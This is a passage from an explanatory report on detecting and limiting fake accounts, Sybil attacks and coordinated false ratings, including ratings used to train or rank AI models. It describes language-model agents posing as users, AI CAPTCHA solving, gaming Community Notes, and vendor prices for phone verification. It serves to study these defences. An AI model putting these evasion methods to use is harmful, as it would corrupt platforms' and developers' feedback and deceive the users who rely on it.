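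The limit is looser where honest users also form dense groups. When fans all rate the same obscure records, for example, a fake group has to be denser than theirs to stand out.

#### Tests on Amazon and Twitter

To test FRAUDAR, Hooi and colleagues added 200 fake accounts and 200 targets to a sample of 2,000 Amazon users and 2,000 products. They tried no camouflage, random camouflage, camouflage aimed at popular products, and hijacked accounts. FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 in all four cases once the fake accounts had created at least 4% of their possible links to the targets. Another method, SPOKEN, reached 0.9 only without camouflage and when that share was above 6%.

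This test was fairly easy because, at 4%, each fake account rated eight targets on average, while the honest users in the sample had rated between one and two products each.

The team also ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, with 68% of the possible links between them present. The average follower in the group therefore followed more than 2,900 of the 4,313 accounts.

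People who didn't know which accounts the algorithm had picked then checked samples by hand. They judged 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen accounts and 25% of accounts with similar numbers of followers. Many in the group had advertised services that sell followers. These results are good evidence of fraud in the group as a whole, but a site that banned everyone in it might have removed many innocent people.

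Later work found the same weakness. In *A Contrast Metric for Fraud Detection in Rich Graphs* (2019), Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos write that methods of this type tend to include more accounts than necessary, which lowers accuracy and creates more manual work. Two of the three had helped develop FRAUDAR. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018), which proposes a competing algorithm, found that FRAUDAR resisted camouflage but produced many false positives when each fake account added 20 extra links.

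#### Campaigns with one target

The same 2018 paper found that FRAUDAR handles unbalanced groups badly, such as many accounts with few targets. The density formula explains why. With every link given a weight of 1, compare three groups:

| Accounts | Targets | Links | Density |
|--|--|--|--|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 6.67 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.995 |

Two hundred accounts that rate only the same single target have a lower density, measured as links per member, than three accounts that share two targets. Adding accounts doesn't help the defender, because each brings one link and one member, so the density never reaches 1. The actual link weights lower it further. An honest product whose customers have reviewed nothing else has the same pattern of links.

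*Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) notes that a fraudster can dilute a group by spreading the work over more accounts. FRAUDAR therefore counters camouflage, but an attacker can still dilute the group by buying more accounts. The 200 false ratings in the MIT experiments would not form a dense group if each came from a separate account.

### Detectors that combine text with the network

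FRAUDAR's standard score doesn't use the text of reviews. A graph neural network can combine that text with the links between reviewers and targets. It gives each item in the network a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates the list with information from the item's neighbours. Training determines which combinations of evidence it treats as signs of fraud.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents FraudSquad, a detector that links two reviews if the same user wrote both, if they give the same product the same number of stars, or if they appeared on the same product in the same month. The small language model BERT turns each review's text into an embedding. FraudSquad then combines this with the embeddings of linked reviews, and any labels that moderators have already given those reviews, to produce a fraud score.

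To test FraudSquad, Liu and colleagues had three open models each write roughly 2,500 positive reviews for 500 Amazon products with poor ratings. They simulated posting these reviews from existing users' accounts. They also tested FraudSquad on hotel reviews that Yelp's filter had hidden, and on paid promotional campaigns from a Chinese question-and-answer site in 2015.

| Fakes | AUC | Precision | Recall |
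|--|--|--|--|
| Written by Qwen2 72B | 0.9998 | 92% | 99% |
| Written by Llama 3 8B | 0.9994 | 91% | 98% |
| Written by a 32B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.9993 | 89% | 96% |
| Paid campaigns on the Chinese site | 0.994 | 99.9% | 88% |
| Reviews that Yelp hid | 0.70 | 34% | 38% |

FraudSquad needed labels for only 1% of the Amazon reviews, including about 25 fakes. The fakes had a lot in common, which makes this less remarkable than it would be against varied attackers. Each hijacked account posted exactly two five-star fakes, each within five days of the product's first genuine review. All the fake reviews in a set came from one model and one prompt.

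A simple recurrent network using only the text reached an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97 on the machine-written sets, but 0.56 on Yelp. It had probably learned to recognise one model's style, which an attacker could change by switching models.

The cut-off also helped. Liu and colleagues knew that 2.8% of the Amazon reviews were fake, so they flagged the top 3%. The operator of a real site would have to guess what share was fake.

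The Chinese results are more encouraging because the data came from real campaigns. Adding the network improved on text embeddings alone in all five datasets, most clearly in the two with human-written fakes. But Liu and colleagues suggest that these campaigns left unusually clear patterns.

#### An outside test at JD.com

Lu and colleagues at JD.com built the retrieval system JARVIS and had not developed FraudSquad. They trained and tested several published methods, including FraudSquad, on 300,000 of the company's reviews from 15 product categories.

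| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|--|--|--|--|
| FraudSquad | 68.6% | 60.1% | 0.641 |
| He and colleagues' network method | 80.3% | 81.5% | 0.809 |
| JD.com's previous system | 95.3% | 83.0% | 0.887 |
| JARVIS | 98.8% | 90.1% | 0.942 |

FraudSquad did far worse on JD.com than on the Amazon fakes, even though Lu and colleagues had trained it on JD.com's own data. The older network method beat it by a wide margin. This suggests that FraudSquad's near-perfect scores on the Amazon fakes came largely from how Liu and colleagues had constructed those fakes.

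The table isn't a fair comparison of the methods, however. Lu and colleagues had an incentive to tune their own system carefully, and they don't explain how they labelled the reviews. He and colleagues' method judges products, so someone had to adapt it to judge reviews. JARVIS can also use links from shared devices and internet addresses, which public data doesn't contain. An attacker who uses each account only once may still run many of them from the same phone.

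### Fake users that a language model operates

The machine-written reviews in FraudSquad's tests came from accounts with a fixed routine, but an agent can also invent the routine. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes Agent4SR, a simulated attack on recommender systems, which suggest products based on users' ratings. A language model invents a person who would plausibly like the target product, then rates and reviews other products as that person would. The attack chooses a varied set of these invented people so that the fake accounts don't all resemble one another.

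The researchers tested the attack on three small Amazon datasets with between 880 and 3,441 users, adding fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. On the book data, the attack raised one recommender's predicted rating for the target by 0.74 stars. Fake users with random ratings for everything except the target raised it by 0.65, so the more elaborate disguise added only 0.09 stars.

Agent4SR's main advantage was avoiding detection. Two existing detectors had their worst precision and recall on the Agent4SR users. Both detectors came from a field where detection relies mostly on ratings, so the result provides little evidence about methods that also use text or timing.

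#### Why TH-GNN's results are unreliable

The obvious next test is a detector that uses text, network and timing together. Swarup and colleagues' TH-GNN does so, and they compare it with three other detectors on four datasets and five kinds of attack, including Agent4SR. They also removed parts of the detector to measure what each contributed, with one fake for every 100 genuine users:

| Version | Reported F1 | Fakes caught | False alarms |
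|--|--|--|--|
| Full detector | 0.872 | 89.6% | 4.1% |
| Without text | 0.839 | 86.1% | 5.7% |
| With a simpler network | 0.830 | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Without timing | 0.821 | 84.3% | 6.5% |

If these numbers were right, timing would matter most and text least. But the published results contradict one another in several ways:

- For each detector and attack, the average false-alarm rate is the same to three decimal places on all four datasets. TH-GNN's rate against Agent4SR is 0.044 every time, although one dataset has 6,040 users and another has 294,000.
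- For each detector and attack, the gap between the detection rate and F1 is also the same on every dataset. TH-GNN's gap against Agent4SR is always 0.009.
- A detector that uses only review text has an F1 of 0.80 against random fakes in MovieLens, a set of film ratings without any review text. Swarup and colleagues themselves write that this detector does no better than chance when there is no text.
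- The F1 scores don't follow from the other figures. With five fakes per 100 genuine users, the highest rate they tested, catching 83% of the fakes means catching 4.15 of them. A false-alarm rate of 4.4% adds 4.4 genuine users. Precision is then 49% and F1 is 0.61, but the paper reports 0.82.

The same arithmetic undermines the test of the detector's parts. With one fake per 100 genuine users, the full detector would catch 0.9 fakes and flag 4.1 genuine users, so its F1 would be about 0.30 instead of 0.872.

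No ordinary experiment would produce such regular results, and a simple mistake in one column wouldn't explain them all. So neither TH-GNN's reported advantage over text-only detectors nor its ranking of timing above text should count as evidence. Combining the signals is still sensible, and the Amazon study supports it with better data, but how well it works against fake users of this kind is still unknown.

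### New targets and short histories

Network detectors need links to work with, and a new product has few. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, measured how much this matters. Their detector looks for accounts whose neighbours lack variety and whose patterns of links repeat. They divided new Amazon products by the number of reviews:

| Reviews of the product | Accuracy | AUC |
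|--|--|--|
| More than 200 | 89.8% | 0.945 |
| 50 to 200 | 81.7% | 0.885 |
| Fewer than 50 | 74.5% | 0.835 |

The five other detectors in the comparison declined in much the same way, so this is probably a general limit. Zhang and colleagues say their detector had the highest F1 score at every size, but in their own results a standard graph neural network scored slightly higher on Amazon each time. Their detector did have the highest AUC on Amazon.

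They also tested whether a detector trained on one site works on another. After training on Amazon, it reached an AUC of 0.858 on Yelp without any Yelp labels, and 0.898 after further training on 5% of them. On the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, a version that used only the network reached 0.760. Some patterns of collusion therefore carry over between sites, but much less well to a different kind of platform in another language.

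Before running the tests, the researchers removed every reviewer with fewer than three reviews. The Agent4SR experiments likewise kept only real users and products with at least five interactions. Such filtering is common because short histories give a detector little to learn from. However, it means the Amazon results above don't cover accounts that post once and disappear, which an attacker would use to avoid leaving shared links.

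### Attackers who know about the detector

In most of these tests, the attacker follows a fixed plan regardless of the detector. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies attackers who respond to the detector. In its simulated attack, MonTi, a gang adds new accounts to a network so that a graph neural network will classify the gang's existing fraudulent items as genuine. MonTi chooses the new accounts' features and links at the same time, because a detector uses both. It outperformed earlier attacks of this type on five real networks, including some built from data on spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud.

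Such attacks work because a graph neural network classifies an item partly by its neighbours, and an attacker who can create neighbours can influence the result. FRAUDAR resists this better because its score for a group depends only on the links inside the group and the popularity of the targets, but it cannot learn subtler patterns from labelled examples.

MonTi assumes that the fraudulent items must stay in the network and need to be hidden. An attacker who can get new accounts could more simply use each one for a single rating and never connect it to anything else. How practical this is depends on how hard the platform makes it to get accounts.

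## Making each fake account cost more

An attacker who uses each account only once needs a steady supply of new ones, which costs very little at 25 cents each. A platform can try to raise the price or limit each person to one account.

### Douceur's argument

Douceur separates entities from identities. An entity is a real person or machine, and an identity is a name that it presents to others. A verifier that receives only messages cannot see how many entities are behind the names. It can learn about them from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from identities that it has already accepted. Douceur takes away the authority and shows that the other two sources fail:

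1. A test separates two identities only if one party could not pass it for both. The verifier therefore has to demand something scarce, such as computing power, but no more than the weakest honest user has. An attacker with 100 times that amount can pass as 100 users.
2. The verifier has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker passes under one name, reuses the same computer to pass under the next, and can continue without limit.
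3. Suppose the verifier also accepts any newcomer that ten accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who controls ten accepted identities can vouch for as many new ones as they like, and an attacker with enough resources can get those ten alone.
4. The honest vouchers have to coordinate their tests too. If 1,000 of them test newcomers at different times, an attacker with the weakest computer can show a different name to each group of ten and obtain 100 identities.

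A system without a central authority is safe only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer needs more parties to vouch for it than there are dishonest parties. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system and concludes that one party can always pose as several.

Douceur's argument is convincing for strangers who exchange only messages. An AI developer runs a central service and decides who gets an account, but the authority in Douceur's argument has to know which person is behind each account, and a developer who has only an email address does not. It also can't ask millions of users to take a test at the same moment. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for an authority to ensure that everyone gets exactly one identity.

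Making each fake account use up something the attacker cannot reuse can help, because the attacker's budget then limits the number of accounts. Money is used up in this way, but a person's attention is not, because one person can pass any number of tests one after another.

### Trust between users

Social networks offer a different scarce resource, the trust of real people. An attacker can create any number of Sybil accounts and link them to one another, but a link to a genuine account, called an attack edge, requires the consent of that account's owner. If there are few attack edges, they form a small cut, meaning that removing those few links would separate all the Sybils from everyone else.

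A random walk, which moves from account to account by following a randomly chosen link at each step, rarely crosses a small cut. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, give the following bound for a walk that starts at a random honest account:

probability of crossing an attack edge ≤ g × l / n

Here g is the number of attack edges, l is the number of steps and n is the number of honest accounts. With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the probability is at most 2%. With 100,000 attack edges, the formula gives an upper limit of 200%, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

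In their earlier system, SybilGuard, each account decides in advance which link a walk will leave by, depending on the link it arrived by. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. A verifier accepts an account if the account's walk meets the verifier's own walk and the account has registered at the meeting point. All the Sybil walks that enter the honest network through one attack edge follow a single path, which has room for only a limited number of registrations. In a simulated network of a million honest accounts, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 Sybils per attack edge, while SybilLimit, which uses many shorter walks, accepted about ten.

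An attacker would need about 500 attack edges to outnumber the honest accounts against SybilGuard, and nearly 100,000 against SybilLimit. But influencing a model may not require a majority. The MIT attack would need only 200 accounts, which takes 20 attack edges at ten Sybils per edge.

Attack edges have also been cheap. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) cites a market in which attackers could connect fake accounts with 1,000 users for $26 or less. At $26 per 1,000, 20 edges cost about 50 cents and 100,000 cost $2,600.

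#### SybilRank

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues present SybilRank in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. The system ranks accounts by suspicion and leaves the decision to human inspectors. It first gives a quantity called trust to a few accounts that staff have checked. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. After a few steps, the system divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result.

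In one example, a single link (the attack edge) connects a group of five genuine accounts to a group of four fake ones (Sybils), and two of the genuine accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four steps, the genuine accounts have between 30 and 48 units per link and the Sybils have between 5 and 18. The system has to stop early because trust keeps flowing across the attack edge. Eventually every account would have 27 units per link, and the ranking would be useless.

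If the attacker places attack edges at random and the honest network is well connected, the number of Sybils that outrank genuine accounts grows at most in proportion to g × log n. This again limits the number of such Sybils per attack edge, however many Sybils the attacker creates.

SybilRank did well on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. By comparison, only about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected because of user reports were fake. In a later test on Tuenti, however, Boshmaf and colleagues found that only 43% of SybilRank's lowest 20,000 accounts were fake.

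Their own system, Íntegro, reached 95%. It predicts which genuine users are likely to accept requests from fake accounts and gives those users' links less weight. The attacker doesn't control these users' accounts, so this signal is harder to manipulate than the fakes' own behaviour.

#### Honest communities and scattered Sybils

SybilGuard and similar defences depend on honest users forming one well-connected group. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared four such systems in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* and found that all of them favour the community around a trusted account. When honest users form several communities with few links between them, the systems can mistake one of these communities for a group of Sybils.

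Across eight real networks, detection was worse where community structure was stronger (correlation −0.81). In the most divided networks, the systems did little better than chance. When the attacker could choose where to place attack edges in a network of Facebook graduate students, the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning Sybils tended to rank above genuine users. SybilRank partly addresses the problem of community structure by starting with trusted accounts in many communities. At Tuenti, this required staff to inspect only about 100 accounts.

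The other assumption, that attack edges are scarce, held up poorly on Renren, then China's largest social network. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as Sybils. Only 20% of them had a link to another Sybil. The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million attack edges. That is 155 attack edges per Sybil, whereas SybilLimit tolerates about one for every ten Sybils.

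The links between Sybils appeared at random points in the accounts' histories, so Yang and colleagues concluded that most were accidents. The attackers' software sought out popular users, and some of those were Sybils. SybilRank does not need Sybils to link to one another, so the lack of clustering alone would not defeat it. The millions of attack edges are the greater problem. Cao and colleagues suggest counting only strong relationships, which would remove many casual friendships but also leave some honest users with few links.

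The Renren Sybils were easier to detect from their friend requests. People accepted 26% of them, compared with 79% of ordinary users' requests. Flagging accounts that sent more than 40 requests an hour caught about 70% of a sample of Sybils and no genuine users. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a later Facebook system that uses similar evidence, namely whom a new account approaches and how those people respond. The paper reports an AUC above 0.9 for accounts that have sent only a few requests.

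Chatbots and model leaderboards usually have no data on friendships between users to analyse. A developer could get this data by requiring users to log in through a social network, but would then depend on that network's defences against fake accounts and exclude everyone who doesn't use it.

### Phone numbers, payment and account age

Many sites require new users to enter a code sent by text message. Vendors get around this check with "farms" of SIM cards and virtual numbers, and sell each verification separately. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. OpenAI is among the services covered, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

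| Country of the phone number | One verification | 200 accounts |
|--|--|--|
| Japan | $4.93 | $986 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $648 |
| United States | $0.26 | $52 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $20 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $16 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. This is good evidence that regulation can raise the price of an account. At the Japanese price, the 2,060 accounts in the leaderboard example would cost about $10,200 instead of $515. But if a site accepts numbers from many countries, attackers can buy the cheapest ones, and accepting only expensive numbers would exclude most of the world.

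Prices on different platforms show the same effect. Verifying an account cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose on average by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where someone can register an account in one country and use it in another. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer doesn't display a phone number either, so an attacker can usually buy the cheapest number the site accepts.

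A working account costs more than the advertised price because some phone numbers and accounts fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as business numbers, and many platforms now block them. An account can also fail after registration, as happened to about 9,000 of the 10,000 that IntelEye bought.

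Governments have begun to act against the suppliers. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but continued to sell numbers from other countries.

A payment requirement is harder to avoid. If a developer counted ratings only from people with a $20 monthly subscription, 200 separate accounts would cost an attacker $4,000 for the first month. But the ratings would then come only from people willing and able to pay, whose preferences may differ from those of other users.

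A minimum account age forces an attacker to wait, but an attacker can open many accounts early and let them all age at the same time. Accounts with a history or special status are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes one shop offering TikTok accounts with 1,000 followers and another offering Google Ads agency accounts for between £5 and €300.

### CAPTCHAs against AI

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), and every AI model tested did far worse. That gap has since closed for some puzzle types. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked them to select an animal and 80–90% of a harder type called Bingo.

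An attacker who can retry needs only a moderate success rate. If attempts are independent, a model that solves 40% of puzzles has a 78% chance of getting through within three attempts. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled most with puzzles that required exact positions, counting or a sequence of clicks. They reduced the best models' success rate on an animal puzzle from over 95% to zero by adding precise positions and implicit counting.

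Liu and colleagues designed 27 new puzzle types. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. The comparison favours the puzzles, because the researchers kept only types that Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of the time in a pilot and people solved more than 90% of the time. The study shows that such puzzles existed in early 2026, but they may not stay hard for newer models.

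They argue that the cost would deter attackers, since GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122. Gemini 3 Flash is a better guide to what a thrifty attacker would spend. It solved 3.2% of the puzzles for $6.50 in total, or at most about $1.50 per success. It would need about 31 attempts per account, so a strict limit on failed attempts would be a stronger obstacle than the price.

Sites can also check how a visitor solves a puzzle. In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues (*HLL*) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90%. They ran a second version of eight types that also required a plausible record of clicks, drags and intermediate steps.

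| Model | Correct answer only | Correct answer and plausible actions |
|--|--|--|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

The models used a general browser-control interface, without software to imitate human hand movements. An attacker could write such software, and newer models have come out since, so a determined attacker could probably reach higher rates now.

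No puzzle can cost an attacker more than paying a person to solve it. Yu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can copy a CAPTCHA to another website, where visitors will solve it to get in. Commercial solving services now combine AI with human workers, according to Wang and colleagues. People needed an average of 31 seconds for the new puzzles that defeated GPT-5.2. At that speed, a worker paid $5 an hour could solve 200 in an hour and three-quarters, for about $9.

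### Proof that an account belongs to a distinct person

A rich attacker can still buy many accounts at a higher price. Personhood credentials are meant to limit each person to one account. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea in *Personhood Credentials* as a way for people to show that they are real without revealing who they are. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to use it to trace the person across websites.

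One way to meet both requirements works as follows:

1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they have not enrolled before.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without learning what it is.
3. To join a website, the phone combines the secret with the website's name to compute a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym, without showing which one.
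4. If the same person tries to join again, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the website refuses the second account. On another website the pseudonym is different, so the two sites cannot match their records.

The issuer is the trusted authority in Douceur's argument. It resists AI better than a CAPTCHA does because enrolment can require people to appear in person, which software cannot fake.

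The best-known deployed system is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and the system checks that nobody with the same irises has already enrolled. It launched in 2023 under the name Worldcoin and expanded to the United States in 2025. European Union law instead requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. People can use the wallets to prove facts such as their age and to operate under pseudonyms, but one person can create several pseudonyms. To limit each person to one account, a website would need an additional rule.

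#### Privacy, exclusion and control

Critics worry that these credentials will end the anonymity they are meant to protect. Using a separate pseudonym for each website reduces this risk, because even an issuer and a website that share their records should not be able to identify the user. Pseudonyms don't protect the data collected at enrolment, though, and people can't replace their irises if that data leaks. Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting data there in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's authority barred the company from paying people for scans, saying payment could compromise their consent.

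People without identity documents, a suitable phone or an enrolment office nearby may be unable to get a credential. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers with different methods, which would help. But each additional issuer weakens the limit on accounts per person, because someone who enrols with five issuers can have five accounts on any website that accepts all of them. That may be acceptable, since five accounts are far fewer than a campaign needs. A developer can also let everyone use a chatbot and require a credential only before it trains on a person's ratings, though the model would then not learn from the preferences of people without one.

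The objection about central control is harder to answer. An issuer could refuse credentials to its opponents, revoke them, or create credentials for people who don't exist. This especially matters for influence campaigns, because states run many of them and would also be among the main issuers. Competing issuers and outside audits reduce the danger within a country, but a website that accepts credentials from every government still has to either trust each one not to invent citizens or cap the number of accounts it accepts from any one issuer.

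### Hired and rented accounts

All these defences fail when a real person lends an account or acts on someone else's instructions. That person has real friends and a real phone number, can solve puzzles meant to block bots, and is entitled to a credential. The Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook were already using real people in this way.

Identity checks have not ended the trade in accounts. DomainTools found that the shop selling TikTok accounts listed some as "real-name verified", which suggests that they had passed China's national identity checks. Worldcoin acknowledged in 2023 that some people had been paid to enrol and hand over their credential to someone else. A site could make it harder to sell an account outright by asking the holder to show their face at every login. But a person who rents out their account could still log in when asked, or cast the votes themselves.

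Prices for paid activity are low as well. COTSI cites research from 2022–23 in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Much of this activity probably came from automated accounts, so the prices reflect what manipulation cost under the defences of the time, not what human workers charge. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, buys fake engagement every year to test platforms. In its sixth annual test, it found that fake engagement was still widely available.

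Ott and colleagues paid one dollar for each invented hotel review, which gives a rough price for human labour. At that rate, 200 people would supply 200 false ratings for $200. The real price might be lower, because a thumbs-up takes much less effort than a review, although people might want more for the use of a credential they can get only once.

A limit of one account per person still forces an operator who wants 20,000 accounts to find and pay 20,000 people. Any of them may talk, and recruitment on that scale is hard to keep secret. Researchers were able to watch the Amazon sellers' Facebook groups, for example. Without the limit, the operator can buy 20,000 American phone verifications for about $5,200 and run all the accounts alone.

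## Limiting how much any group of accounts can change

A developer who can't tell false ratings from honest ones can still limit how far the false ones move the result. Take 1,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The honest ratings range evenly from 40 to 60, so they average 50, and every false rating is 100. The final score depends on how the developer combines them:

| Rule | 5% false | 30% false |
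|--|--|--|
| Mean | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Median (the middle rating) | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| Mean with one rating per account, if ten accounts gave all the false ratings | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mean with one rating per account, if every false rating has its own account | 52.5 | 65.0 |

The median moves less than the mean because it ignores how extreme the false ratings are. It fails completely once more than half of the ratings are false, and it gives little protection when honest raters disagree. If raters choose between two answers, the median is the majority's choice. When honest raters split 52 to 48, false ratings that make up 5% of the total can reverse the outcome.

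The cap of one rating per account works well against ten busy accounts but does nothing against an attacker who opens 300, which would cost $75 at 25 cents each. A cap helps only if new accounts start with very little influence.

### Accounts that earn their influence

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, makes accounts earn their influence in a recommender system. They summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). Ratings arrive one at a time, and each one changes the system's prediction of how much a particular user will like an item:

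1. When an account rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved the prediction.
2. When the user later rates the same item, the system checks whether that move made the prediction more or less accurate, and raises or lowers the account's credit accordingly.
3. On the next item, the system scales down the account's influence so that the most harm it could do equals its credit plus a small allowance, *c*/*n*.

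With *c* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the allowance is 0.01, so a new account can add at most 0.01 to the prediction error. An account that has already removed 0.50 of error can add at most 0.51. No account can add more than 0.01 of net error, so 1,000 fake accounts can add at most 10 in total, however many items they rate.

An account earns credit by being right early. Copying other people earns almost none, because the prediction has already moved by the time the copy arrives. An attacker therefore has to first do nearly as much good as the harm they plan to do later.

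Honest newcomers start with the same small allowance, so the system ignores much of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). With *c* = 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles this limit. They also proved that no other method with the same protection can lose much less in the worst case, because telling an informed person from a random guesser takes many ratings. Resisting an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore mean ignoring honest raters altogether.

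The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, not the errors it may cause in later predictions. The method also favours people who rate often, and the many reviewers who write only once would have almost no influence.

#### DSybil

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *DSybil*, designed a similar defence for sites such as Digg, where users voted for news stories they liked. The system keeps a separate record of trust for each reader, and every other account starts at zero. If the trust of a story's voters adds up to at least 1, the system recommends that story. If no story qualifies, it picks one at random. The reader's verdict then changes the voters' trust:

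- If a random pick was good, the system divides 0.5 units of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of all the story's voters.
- If a story that already had enough trust was good, nothing changes.
- If the story was bad, the system halves its voters' trust.

Fake accounts therefore can't build up trust by voting for stories that the system would have recommended anyway. If ten new accounts vote for a good random pick, each ends up with 0.1 units. After four more such votes, an account has 1.6 units, enough for its vote alone to get a story recommended. If a million fake accounts had joined the first vote, each voter would have received only about 0.000001 units. An honest voter would then need 20 more votes instead of four, so even a huge number of fakes would delay honest voters without shutting them out.

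This is why the total damage grows only with the logarithm of the number of fakes. The expected number of bad recommendations is at most

(1 + 2p) / (p × f) × D × log₂(4(W + M))

with the logarithm rounded up. Here p is the share of stories that are good, and W and M are the largest numbers of honest and fake voters on any story. D is the smallest number of honest users with the reader's taste who, between them, voted for a share f of the good stories. With p = 0.5, f = 0.6, D = 5 and W = 1,239, the limit is about 530 bad recommendations if each story has 10,000 fake voters, and 1,200 if it has 10 billion. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

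A test of the system used a year of Digg data with 44.7 million votes. With 10 billion fake voters on each story, about 12% of recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 6% if the reader had used the system for a day before the attack began, and to 4% with a month of prior use.

These results depend on a few very active honest voters. D was below 5 in the Digg data, but it would have been about 240 if everyone had voted equally often. The data also didn't show who shared a reader's taste, so the researchers chose those users at random and assumed they made up at least 1% of the site. A reader with rarer tastes would get much less help.

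A language model's developer would have to take the reader's place and have trusted staff judge which accounts had been right. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a cheaper check. The developer shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer that model's answers. But an attacker who can recognise a good answer can pass this check and then use the extra weight to promote a falsehood, so the developer would still need to limit how much harm an account could do with the weight it had earned.

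### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking rewards support from people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model at its core:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

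A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm learns the positions, which usually correspond to political views, from patterns in the ratings. It shows a note publicly if the note's helpfulness score is above 0.40.

Suppose the average rating is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and they hold positions of either −0.5 or +0.5. Leaving out the penalties that keep the estimates small, two notes might score as follows:

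| Note | Support at −0.5 | Support at +0.5 | Overall support | Helpfulness |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 0.10 |
| B | 85 of 100 | 765 of 900 | 85% | 0.45 |

The algorithm shows Note B but not Note A. Another 10,000 supporters at +0.5 would not change Note A's score, because the algorithm already attributes their support to the note's position.

#### How groups can fake agreement

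An account's position depends on its past ratings, which its owner chooses. Selvam and colleagues simulated a group whose accounts first built up rating histories on different sides and then all supported the same note. Among notes with below-median helpfulness, fewer than ten such ratings could push 7.0% over the threshold. The figure was 10.7% if the accounts could take any position within the wider range found among real users. The group could not push a note over the threshold if the system had already judged it unhelpful.

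They estimate the cost at $30.50 per note, nearly all of it for ten accounts' phone plans at $3 a month each. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If a note's supporters are all on one side, a low rating from someone further out on that side raises the algorithm's estimate of how much people on the other side would like the note.

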